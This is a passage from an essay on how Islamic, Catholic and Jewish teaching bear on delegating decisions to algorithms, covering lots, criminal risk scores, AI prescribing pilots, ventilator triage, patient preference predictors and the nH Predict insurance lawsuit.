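Muhammad drew lots among his wives to decide who would travel with him, and Muslim jurists developed rules for the practice, which they call *qur'a*. Al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century jurist in Egypt, forbade it where one party has the better right, because the lot could destroy that right. Where claims are equal, he thought it prevented resentment. Abu Hanifa's school was warier, because using lots to settle rights looked too much like gambling. In one hadith a dying man frees six slaves, more than the law lets him give away, so Muhammad draws lots and frees two of them. Abu Hanifa would have freed a third of each man and let him work off the rest.

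In the *Summa Theologiae*, II-II, question 95, article 8, Aquinas says that people cast lots to find out who should get something, what to do, or what will happen. Only the first question can be left to chance, and he sees little wrong with doing so when people cannot agree on how to divide something. Casting lots to learn the future means asking God or demons. Asking demons is always wrong, and asking God requires real need and reverence. Aquinas also rules out choosing church officials by lot, and explains that Matthias was chosen that way because the Holy Spirit had not yet come, as it would at Pentecost.

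He quotes a case from Augustine that resembles one a benefits office might face. You have something that you can give to only one person, and two people come to you with equal need and equal ties to you. Augustine thinks nothing would be fairer than drawing lots.

In these cases, people judge first and use the lot only to settle what their judgment leaves open. The disciples considered only men who had been with Jesus since his baptism by John, and they put forward two. Similarly, a housing office with 40 apartments may draw lots among 100 families whom caseworkers have found equally needy. This seems acceptable even though nobody decides which families go without. The choice requires no conscience or prudence because there is nothing left to weigh. Every family has had a caseworker's attention, and the caseworkers are answerable for finding the claims equal. A non-delegation principle is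 therefore plausible only where there is still something to judge.

One could object that believers did not think of casting lots as mechanical, since Proverbs 16:33 says that the lot's every decision comes from the Lord. But Aquinas allows people to divide goods by plain chance, and anyone who thinks God governs dice should think God governs software as well.

A tradition that accepts blind chance can still reject risk scores, even though they are informed estimates, because a score does a different job. An office draws lots when it can find no more relevant differences between people, but it uses a score to find those differences. A family that loses the draw learns only that it was unlucky, while a man refused a loan because of his score learns that the bank expects people like him not to repay. That may be a good reason to refuse him, but a person could judge whether it is a good reason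 in his case. Unlike a fair lot, a score can also reflect its makers' preferences, as the generic hiring program did.

Choosing by score is more like drawing lots when the scores are close. If two applicants score 61 and 62 and the gap is mostly statistical noise, picking the higher scorer is more or less random, but it looks like a judgment on their merits. Using a lottery would be more honest because it would be clear that the choice was random.

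In Joshua 7, the casting of lots works rather like a risk score. Joshua casts lots to find out who stole forbidden plunder, and they single out a man called Achan. In the Talmud, Achan protests that if Joshua drew lots between himself and the high priest, the lot would have to fall on one of them. Joshua has no answer. He begs Achan not to discredit lots, because Israel will need them to divide the land, and urges him to confess. In the biblical account Achan does confess, and Joshua still sends men to his tent, where they find the plunder. A welfare office that uses scores to choose which files to investigate could cite Joshua as a precedent, provided that somebody then checks those files for evidence.

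## Repentance, mercy and criminal risk scores

Joshua could check the result of the lots by sending men to search Achan's tent, but a judge cannot check a risk score this way, because the crime it predicts has not happened and may never happen. American courts use these scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Religious critics object mainly that the scores leave no room for repentance, but repentance matters much more in some of these decisions than in others.

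### How a score works

Statisticians build a risk score from the records of people whom courts released in the past. They check which of these people were later arrested again and assign points to the features that those who were rearrested tended to share. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges in dozens of American jurisdictions receive when they first decide on bail, uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. It rates the risk of a new crime and the risk of missing court, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violence. A local formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation. Most tools now in use are about this simple, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges.

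Criminal risk scores are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means that, given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the tools gave the reoffender the higher score 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The records behind the scores also count arrests and convictions rather than crimes, so they depend partly on where the police look.

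Suppose a tool rates 100 people as high risk, and 60 of them reoffend while 40 do not. The tool may be working as intended, since "high risk" may mean a 60 percent chance of reoffending. But all 100 look the same on the day of the decision, and a judge who follows the tool will lock up all of them. One of the 40 may have fully repented. Another may never have been dangerous but have a record like that of people who were. If the judge releases everyone instead, 60 people will reoffend, and many of their crimes will have victims.

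In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, using the records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled 44.9 percent of Black defendants higher-risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. The company that sells COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races, a claim compatible with ProPublica's finding.

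In a hypothetical example, a tool scores two groups of 200 defendants each. In both groups, 60 percent of the people with a high score reoffend, as do 20 percent of those with a low score. The tool gives a high score to 100 people in the first group. Of the 120 people in that group who never reoffend, 40, or a third, had a high score. In the second group, the tool gives a high score to only 50 people. Of the 140 who never reoffend, 20, or a seventh, had a high score. Each score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high score in the first group. Except in very unusual circumstances, no tool can remove both kinds of inequality when the groups reoffend at different rates.

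### What Francis said about past behavior

The religious principle is that past conduct should not take away a person's chance to change. *Antiqua et Nova*, issued by Vatican departments, says in paragraph 94 that nobody should use past behavior to deny a person "the opportunity to change, grow, and contribute to society." It is quoting Francis's *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, a speech to technologists and church officials on March 27, 2023. In paragraph 102 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV quotes the end of the same passage when he writes that automated systems do not know mercy, forgiveness or "the hope that people are able to change" (English text from the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales).

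Francis stated a rule about what people must not let algorithms do, whereas Leo describes what algorithms lack. Francis's rule forbids only using someone's past to deny them the opportunity to change. Courts could still consider what a defendant did, as every criminal court must, and the rule would not obviously forbid a score that got an addict into treatment instead of jail.

None of these passages is about criminal courts. Francis spoke of "social and economic decision-making," the Vatican departments apply his words to social scoring, and Leo discusses jobs, credit, public services and reputation. Our Sunday Visitor's *Pope Francis calls for ‘ethical and responsible’ AI development* presented the 2023 speech as a complaint about sentencing software, but the official English text does not mention sentencing.

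Francis applied the idea to prisoners in his G7 address of June 2024, with the example of software that advises judges on home confinement. It uses categories such as the type of offense, behavior in prison and psychological assessments. Francis warned that it might also have access to an inmate's ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and that even an old unpaid parking fine could affect the result. He objected that people are always developing and are "capable of surprising us by their actions," and said that machines cannot take this into account. In January 2023 he had told the Jewish, Muslim and Christian representatives signing the Rome Call that nobody should entrust a decision about a person's life and future to an algorithm, according to *The life and future of a human being must not be left* (2023).

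Leo writes in paragraph 128 that a person's future "is not calculable," but a risk score only estimates how often people with similar records reoffend. A 60 percent risk means that 40 in 100 of them will not. Such an estimate is compatible with free will, just as a registrar can estimate the number of weddings next June without forcing anybody to marry. The better objection is that a man can do little to improve a score based on criminal history. The 61-year-old prisoner whose first arrest came at 15 can do nothing about that arrest, however much he has changed since.

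### What repentance changes

In Ezekiel 18, God says that if a wicked man turns from his sins, none of them will count against him. In chapter 33, God tells a wicked man that he will surely die, but the man lives if he gives back what he stole and starts to do right, so even God's forecast is conditional. Ezekiel also denies that a son bears his father's guilt, which is a good reason to keep facts about a defendant's family out of a risk score.

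But Ezekiel applies the same rule to good people. If a righteous man turns to crime, his earlier goodness will not save him. A parole board that ignored past crimes on Ezekiel's authority would therefore have to ignore past good conduct too, leaving it very little evidence. Unlike God, who knows whether a man has repented, the board has to infer it from what he has done.

Maimonides sets a demanding test of repentance, or *teshuvah*, in his *Laws of Repentance*. A man has completely repented when he meets the same temptation again, is still able to give in, and holds back because he has repented and not because he is afraid or weak. A bank robber can hardly pass this test in prison. Maimonides accepts the repentance of an old man who can no longer commit his sin, but ranks it lower. Risk scores usually fall with age, so an aging burglar gets a lower score whether he regrets his burglaries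 or is just too frail to commit more. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent burglary, but it means that a low score is not evidence of repentance.

Rabbinic courts had practical ways to decide whether someone had changed. Dice players could not testify, for example, but the Talmud says they could regain their standing by breaking their dice and refusing to play even for nothing. A clerk could record such evidence for a program to count. Yet the rabbis did not let repentance cancel a punishment. The Talmud says heaven may forgive a penitent whom a human court has condemned to death, but the court may not. Jewish law therefore offers more support for restoring an offender's standing than for shortening his sentence.

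Muslim scholars usually say that *tawba*, repentance, requires a person to regret the sin, stop committing it, resolve never to return to it, and compensate anyone it harmed. The Quran (5:34) spares bandits only if they repent before the authorities catch them. Many jurists likewise refused to spare a thief who repented only after his case had reached the judge.

Another Islamic maxim tells judges to avoid imposing the fixed penalties, the severe punishments that scripture sets for a few crimes, wherever there is doubt. In one version, a ruler does better to err in pardoning than in punishing, though scholars dispute that version's attribution to Muhammad. The maxim concerns doubt about what the accused did, not about what he will do, so it does not directly cover risk scores. But whoever sets the score at which a court detains someone is also choosing between two kinds of error. A jurist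 who extended the maxim to bail would set that score high, because he would rather release someone who reoffends than jail someone who would not have.

A Christian who objects to risk scores needs to show that the state should make room for repentance, and the duty to forgive one's own enemies does not show that by itself. Jesus tells Peter to forgive a brother seventy-seven times, and he promises paradise to the repentant criminal on the next cross, but the criminal still dies there. John Paul II forgave Mehmet Ali Ağca for shooting him in 1981 and visited him in prison two years later. As the victim, the pope could forgive Ağca but had no authority to release him, and Ağca stayed in an Italian prison until Italy's president pardoned him in 2000.

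### Repentance, classes and mercy

Critics of risk scores often combine three complaints that call for different answers.

One objection is that a score takes no account of repentance, which is true of most current tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list remorse among the things that a judge may notice and a tool that uses only recorded data will miss. But they also list demeanor among the irrelevant cues that mislead judges, and in a courtroom it is hard to tell remorse from good acting. They describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom predicted misconduct better than an algorithm did. The better judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The study does not suggest that they succeeded by recognizing remorse.

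Engineers could also answer this complaint by giving the system more information. A current AI model can read a prisoner's letters and the chaplain's reports, and a record of money paid back to a victim would satisfy part of the Islamic test of repentance. Repentance should hardly come up at a bail hearing, because the law presumes the defendant innocent and the court has not yet found any wrongdoing to repent of.

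Another complaint is that a score treats a person as a member of a class. A judge does the same when she thinks that men like this one always reoffend, and she relies on fewer cases and keeps no record of them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that judges are "black boxes," whereas most criminal risk tools are transparent. The judge does have the advantage of being able to question this particular man. But unless his answers help her predict whether he will reoffend, questioning him will not make her more accurate, and the reason to do it must be that he deserves a hearing anyway.

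The complaint is strongest when a court uses a risk score to lengthen a sentence. If a man gets two extra years because 60 percent of people like him reoffend, he is serving them for something he has not done. The same would be true if a judge added the years on a hunch that he would reoffend, so this is a good objection to punishing people for predicted crimes, whether the prediction comes from an algorithm or a judge.

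The last complaint is that a machine cannot grant mercy. Mercy means punishing less than one has the right to, and a program has no right to punish. Greater accuracy would not change this. But the complaint applies only where the program's output decides the case. If a judge still decides, she can be merciful despite a high score, though the score may make her afraid to be.

### What judges do with scores

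The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sentencing in 2003. According to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they were lenient with young defendants whose scores were high, and they used the scores less over time. The public safety gains that the designers expected did not occur.

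The leniency toward the young looks like mercy. Youth raises a person's statistical risk, but many people also think it makes him less to blame and more likely to change. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, if the judges had always followed the tool, fewer people would have gone to prison and reoffending would have risen slightly. But *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to others. A religious critic could fairly say that the judges' discretion protected young people whom the score would have harmed.

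But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that race predicted when judges used that discretion to depart from the tool's advice, and that Black defendants got longer sentences as a result. It would be hard for a state to keep judges free to spare a 19-year-old without also risking harsher sentences for Black defendants.

Two randomized trials have tested the PSA in bail decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties.

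| Share of all cases | Wisconsin | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA advised release, judge required cash bail: PSA hidden | 9.4% | 52.7% |
| The same, PSA shown | 7.4% | 46.1% |
| PSA advised against simple release, judge released: PSA hidden | 20.7% | 5.0% |
| The same, PSA shown | 17.1% | 5.6% |

Judges were usually more lenient than the PSA in Wisconsin but less lenient in Utah. The Utah figures imply that, of the people for whom the PSA recommended release, judges released about 20 percent when they couldn't see its advice and about 28 percent when they could. Showing judges in Utah the score therefore seems to have led them to release more people. Each jurisdiction also has its own formula for turning risk into advice, so neither trial can show that scores in general are merciful or harsh.

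The Utah judges never met the defendants and heard nothing from them or a lawyer. They worked from a file containing the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they looked up. A human being judged every case, as a non-delegation principle requires, but no judge could have been moved by a defendant's face or voice. The arrangement therefore offers very little to critics who care about attention to the defendant.

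Seeing the PSA did not make the Wisconsin judge's decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The version that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 reaches the same conclusions. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

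Which system is better depends partly on how bad one thinks each error is. For violent crime, in the 2024 analysis, the judge does better than the PSA alone if requiring bail needlessly is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, needless bail has to be at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Anyone who would rather err in pardoning than in punishing thinks needless bail is the worse error, which puts the ratio above 1. That is well over the threshold for violent crime but may fall short of the one for missed dates.

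Imai and colleagues add a criticism that theologians could use. A risk score estimates what a person will do if the court does not intervene, but not whether detaining him would change that. Some people would stay out of trouble either way, and bail would stop others from committing crimes. It would lead a third group to commit crimes they otherwise would not, perhaps because a man who cannot pay loses his job while in jail. The researchers call people who would reoffend either way "hopeless," a word that Francis would surely have rejected. Yet their argument favors releasing these people, since cash bail would not prevent the new crime.

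### Whether judges should be merciful

Suppose two men with identical records commit identical burglaries, and both apologize in court. One judge is moved by the apology and sends the first man home. Another judge, who has heard too many apologies to be moved, sends the second man to prison. The second man has a legitimate complaint. Leviticus 19:15 forbids judges to favor either the poor or the great, and in the Mishnah Rabbi Akiva says there is no mercy in judgment.

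The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy turned this worry into a dilemma in the 1980s. If remorse is a good reason for a lighter sentence, then justice requires a lighter sentence for everyone equally remorseful, and mercy adds nothing. If remorse is not a good reason, the judge should ignore it. A judge is not free to waive a sentence the way a creditor may forgive a debt, because the sentence does not belong to the judge.

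Aquinas partly agrees. In the *Summa Theologiae*, II-II, question 67, article 4, he says that an ordinary judge may not remit a punishment, because the victim and the community both have an interest in it. A ruler may remit it if the victim consents and the public will not suffer. Mercy of this kind spares someone to whom the law properly applies, whereas equity corrects a law that fits a case badly. A Catholic who follows Aquinas here can object to software that decides pardons, but cannot easily object that a score stops trial judges from being merciful, because Aquinas mostly denies them the right to remit punishment.

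The law often gives judges a range, such as two to six years, so a judge who chooses two has not waived any punishment the law requires. But the two burglars can still complain if their sentences depend on which judge they got. Virginia could meet part of this complaint by writing its judges' leniency toward the young into the sentencing rules, where it would apply to Black and white defendants alike. A rule for repentance would be harder to write, because people would soon learn to perform whatever it rewarded.

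The religious objection is most convincing in parole decisions. The law often requires parole boards to consider whether a prisoner has changed, so considering his repentance is part of the board's job rather than a favor to him. A score based mostly on his age and old convictions does not show whether he has changed. But parole boards can also be harsher than scores, for instance when their members fear bad publicity.

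A parole system could respond by treating a low score as enough to release a prisoner, while requiring a person to hear him and give reasons before a high score could keep him in prison. This fits Francis's 2023 rule, because the score would never close off anyone's chance to change. But it conflicts with his statement to the G7 that decisions must always be left to a human being, since a program would decide the easy releases. Although the freed prisoner would have little reason to object, the woman he robbed might, because nobody could tell her that they had considered what he did to her before he was released.

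## Treatment, triage and end-of-life decisions

*Antiqua et Nova* forbids delegating treatment decisions to AI (paragraph 74) and rationing care mainly by cost or efficiency (paragraph 75). The Vatican departments also warn in paragraph 73 that leaving the sick to deal with a machine could make them lonelier. This concern is separate from who decides on treatment, since a doctor could make every decision herself and still leave her patients lonely, while a nurse can keep a patient company as a pump sets the dose.

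Taken literally, paragraph 74 would forbid some machines that keep people alive.

### Devices that act alone

A public automated defibrillator reads the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and determines whether a shock might help. Most models prompt a bystander to press a button, but some deliver the shock automatically. The bystander can check that nobody is touching the patient but usually can't read a heart rhythm, so pressing the button adds no medical judgment. The chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent with each minute of delay, so most of these patients would die if bystanders waited for a doctor. Nevins's exception for cases where delay would endanger life therefore covers these devices.

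Surgeons also implant defibrillators, which may give a shock years later with nobody else in the room. The patient wanted this when he got the device, but he may no longer want it when he is dying of something else. In the last hours of cancer, he can receive repeated, painful shocks unless somebody has switched the device off. Nobody needs to approve each shock, but somebody needs to ask him whether he still wants them.

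An automated insulin pump makes far more decisions. About every five minutes it takes a reading from a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose, while the wearer usually enters only meals. Brown and colleagues reported a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes in 2019. Among those with such a pump, the share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61 to 71 percent, while in the comparison group it stayed at 59 percent.

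Each of those doses is a treatment decision. The doctor's choice to prescribe the pump is a weak defense of leaving those decisions to it, because Arkansas officials also chose the formula that set Tammy Dobbs's care hours. A better defense is that little is left to weigh. Doctor and patient have agreed on a target, and nothing about the patient's life bears on how much insulin is needed to reach that target at 2:15 in the morning. The wearer can also see what the pump is doing and take over. Dobbs could not change the number of hours she was given, and how many she should get was a much more open question.

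Nevins borrows a chart from the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen that rates machines on autonomy and on sensitivity to ethical considerations. Software that recommends drug doses to a doctor has little autonomy. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy but little ethical sensitivity, and the insulin pump belongs in the same category. Nevins worries most about machines that rate high on both. Paragraph 74 could sensibly be read in a similar way, as a rule about decisions that still require someone's judgment.

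### An AI that prescribes

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the 500 patients in the second stage, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. The service costs from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

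The AI treats only adults, uses only creams and gels, and never treats severe acne. It chooses from pre-approved treatments based on photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations. At that rate, reviewers would have changed the treatment for fewer than 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage, and doctors also disagree with one another.

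The first stage is decision support, provided the physician really considers each case, but the later stages delegate the decision, which paragraph 74 forbids. It is hard to say what harm the Vatican's rule would prevent here, because Americans can already buy some acne gels in a pharmacy without anyone judging their case, and a patient who dislikes the treatment the AI chose can stop using it.

In the acne pilot, physicians review less as the AI proves reliable, which makes sense if review is only meant to catch mistakes. But if patients are owed human judgment, a good record with the first 600 doesn't justify withholding it from the next one. Someone who believes this has to object to the third stage even if the AI makes no mistakes, and that objection seems excessive for acne.

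Accountability is a more practical problem. Utah has already let the company Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Under the plan, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state's medical board objected in a letter that the AI would authorize refills independently. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), pointing to the pilot's safeguards and promising to involve the board more. In an early report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of AI Policy said the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorizing every request, and rated no incident above "minor-to-moderate risk."

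Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. In *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has bought malpractice insurance for its AI. That would compensate an injured patient, but it would not show why she got the wrong drug. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and federal law may require approval of the app in Nolla's pilot as a medical device.

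### Scarce ventilators

In 2020, hospitals in several countries feared that they would run out of ventilators. Many American triage plans relied on the SOFA score, which gives a patient 0 to 4 points for the failure of each of six organ systems. A higher total means a greater risk of death. Under guidelines that New York had published in 2015, a triage officer not involved in the patients' treatment would use the score to sort them into groups. The hospital would draw lots if the highest-priority group had more patients than there were ventilators.

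The guidelines deliberately excluded personal judgment, because a doctor who has sat with one patient for a week and has never met the other is badly placed to choose between them. A human being still made the decision, as paragraph 74 requires, but the rules left him little to decide. Triage poses a difficulty for the view that patients are owed individual attention, since giving it to one patient can lead to another's death.

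Paragraph 75 is difficult to apply to triage. The number of lives saved per ventilator is a measure of efficiency, so a broad reading would forbid ordinary triage. The Vatican departments also quote Francis's warning against "penalizing the most fragile," but any score based on survival penalizes them. The departments probably had costs in mind. In a March 2020 note on the pandemic, the Pontifical Academy for Life accepted that doctors may consider how much a patient is likely to benefit, but said that age must not be the only, automatic criterion.

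The SOFA score also predicted death poorly. Raschke and colleagues found in 2021 that its accuracy among COVID patients who needed a ventilator was 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The accuracy of age alone was 0.66. A hospital that chose the more accurate predictor would therefore have sorted patients by age alone, which the Academy did not want.

Jewish law contains both an order of priority for saving lives and reasons to distrust such an order. The Mishnah's tractate Horayot gives a man priority over a woman and a priest priority over a Levite, though a scholar of illegitimate birth comes before an ignorant high priest. But when a man asked Rava whether he might kill someone to save his own life, Rava said no and asked, "Who says that your blood is redder?" Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a leading Israeli authority who died in 1995, thought that hospitals could hardly apply the Mishnah's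 ranking today and should look to medical need and the chance of recovery.

Moshe Feinstein ruled that if two patients arrive together, doctors should treat the one they may be able to cure before one who could gain only a little time. He would not put the young before the old. He also held that a patient whose treatment has begun keeps his place, even if someone with better prospects arrives.

A triage score could help with the first of these rulings, which depends on a forecast, but the last is a serious obstacle. New York's guidelines told hospitals to reassess patients after 48 and 120 hours and let them take a ventilator away from someone who was not improving. Many Orthodox authorities would consider removing the ventilator very close to killing one patient to save another, whether a doctor or a program had done the reassessment.

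### What an unconscious patient would want

When a patient cannot speak, doctors usually ask her family what she would have wanted. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies and found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' wishes correctly 68 percent of the time.

A patient preference predictor is meant to give better estimates by using statistics. Researchers ask many people what treatment they would want in various conditions and look for traits, such as age or religion, that go with particular answers. A program can then estimate how likely a patient with those traits is to want a ventilator. In 2007 the same three researchers tested a very crude version, which predicted that people would want treatment if it gave them at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. In the situations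 they compared, it was right about 78 percent of the time, and so were relatives. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, an AI model trained on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts.

A prediction counts as "right" here if it matches the answers people gave about imagined illnesses. A woman who said she would rather die than lose her speech may feel differently once she has lost it. A predictor trained on healthy people's answers would not account for this change, though her husband might miss it too.

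There is a good Catholic argument for using such a tool. The Catechism lets patients refuse treatment that is too burdensome or out of proportion to its likely result. If they cannot decide, those legally entitled to act for them must respect their reasonable will. Whether a treatment is too burdensome depends partly on the patient, so a better estimate of the patient's view helps the family do its duty. It may also spare relatives some anguish. Wendler and Annette Rid found in 2011 that at least a third of people who had made such decisions for someone else suffered emotionally, often for months or years.

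On the other side, conscience in Catholic theology is a judgment that a person makes, so neither a program's forecast that a patient would refuse treatment nor her husband's guess is itself a refusal. But her husband can take responsibility for the decision, and she may have wanted him to make it even if he got it wrong. Francis's complaint that people can surprise us also applies. Emails that someone wrote before a religious conversion would be a poor guide to what they want afterward, and if a program's only information about a man's religion is that he is Catholic, its forecast can't reflect whether he believes any of the Church's teaching.

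Religious law often limits how far the patient's wishes count. John Paul II taught in 2004 that food and water given through a tube are in principle obligatory for patients in a vegetative state. An Orthodox Jewish family may want to know what halakha requires, and would ask a posek more about the patient's condition than about her preferences. For such families, even a perfect prediction of her preferences would not address their question, unless the prediction was that she would want them to ask the rabbi.

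A program that predicts a patient's wishes seems acceptable as a source of advice for a relative who then decides. Letting the program decide is harder to defend, unless the patient agreed to that in advance, perhaps because she had no family or did not trust the family she had. In that case, following the program would carry out her own decision.

### Stopping treatment

Muslim jurists have long let people rely on doctors in matters of religious duty. A sick person, for example, may break the Ramadan fast on a trustworthy doctor's advice. Many jurists wanted the doctor to be a Muslim. Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350) noted that Muhammad had hired a pagan guide for his escape to Medina, and inferred that Muslims may rely on an unbeliever's expertise, including in medicine. The same reasoning could cover a reliable medical program. According to a hadith, anyone who practices medicine without being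 known for it must pay for the harm he does. A court could easily extend that rule to a company that sells an untested medical program.

Rulings on withdrawing treatment are more specific about who decides. In 1986 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy allowed doctors to remove life support once specialists have found that all brain function has stopped permanently. A Saudi fatwa from the late 1980s lets doctors forgo resuscitation if three competent and trustworthy specialists agree that it would be useless, and gives the family no part in the decision. A program could contribute to the prognosis, but it could hardly count as one of the three specialists. The academy's 2025 resolution on AI does not settle whether that might change.

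Jewish law has produced a plan to let a machine perform an act forbidden to people. Many Orthodox authorities let doctors withhold treatment that only prolongs dying, but forbid them to switch off a ventilator because that act shortens life. Israel's Dying Patient Act of 2005 therefore provided for ventilators on timers. The ventilator stops when the time runs out, and if the staff do not restart it, they have only withheld treatment. People set the timer and decide whether to restart the ventilator, so they delegate the act but keep the judgment. This is close to the opposite of the Arkansas case, in which officials carried out cuts determined by a formula.

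If Leo XIV's ban on entrusting irreversible decisions to machines also applies outside war, it would forbid letting a program decide to stop a ventilator but would probably allow the timer.

### When an insurer stops paying

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, describes the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

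The plaintiffs say that the program in effect made the coverage decisions. UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson told Becker's that the tool is only "a guide" and that coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The court has not yet ruled on this dispute.

The company's account could be technically true and still misleading. Internal documents reportedly show that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the program's projection, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projection of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. An employee in that position has no real authority to depart from the projection, whatever her job description says. Potter also describes a lawsuit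 against another insurer, Cigna, alleging that its doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, physicians signed the denials without judging the individual claims.

The claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Those patients probably had stronger cases than most, so the figure shows very little about the denials that were not appealed. Because so few patients appeal, the right to do so is poor protection.

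The remaining claims in the lawsuit are close to the religious objection. Federal law blocked several claims, but not those based on UnitedHealth's contract, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how the program works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but not its source code. The court also cited a Senate investigation that found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the program.

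The plaintiffs propose overpayment as one measure of damages. In their August memorandum, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they say customers would not have paid the same premiums had they known nH Predict would replace the promised review. On this theory, human judgment was part of what customers bought, and its absence is a loss in itself. UnitedHealth wants to add a new defense against this claim, but the plaintiffs argue that it has waited too long. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and a trial is unlikely before December 2027.

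If the plaintiffs win, they will have established that an insurer must keep a promise of human review. Their claims would not stop an insurer that made no such promise from leaving the decision to a program. Paragraph 75 would apply even without a promise, at least where the aim was to save money. The court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the savings it projected.

### What Catholic hospitals do

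In November 2025 the Pontifical Academy for Life held a congress on AI and medicine with FIAMC, the international federation of Catholic doctors' associations. Leo XIV told the participants that the more fragile a life is, the greater the responsibility of those who care for it, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope asks for extra care when using AI in medicine* (2025). The two organizations' *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025) repeats the rule in paragraph 74 and warns doctors not to be "hypnotized" by the technology. It also asks that doctors be able to explain how an AI reached its recommendation, which few could do with current models. More usefully, it separates errors caused by a doctor's misuse of a system from those for which only the hospital or the company is responsible.

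American Catholic hospitals have adopted a looser rule. *Putting Ethics Into Practice* (Daly, 2026) lists seven norms that came out of a conference at Boston College that spring. One is that humans must remain accountable for all healthcare actions and that professionals should not delegate "moral responsibility" to algorithms. Like paragraph 44 of *Antiqua et Nova*, this norm does not rule out letting software choose the treatment while a doctor remains accountable for it. Another is that AI should widen access to care, especially for people who lack it.

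Daly, who directs a center for theology and ethics in Catholic health care, thinks that such norms achieve little unless they affect executives' performance reviews and pay. The nH Predict case supports his view, since a 1 percent target seems to have influenced employees more than the promise in the contract did.

The hospital systems rely mainly on committees. CommonSpirit, which has 138 hospitals, uses more than 240 AI applications, and its review committee now meets weekly instead of every two weeks, according to Health Progress' *From Principles to Policy* (2026). Catholic Health World's *Ministry leaders say encyclical on artificial intelligence provides valuable direction* (2026) reports that Mercy, which has 55 hospitals, has a council that has guided all its AI decisions and will now study how to apply the encyclical. These committees judge tools, whereas paragraph 74 is about decisions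 on individual patients, so a committee can approve an excellent program without ever learning that the doctors using it have stopped looking at the scans.

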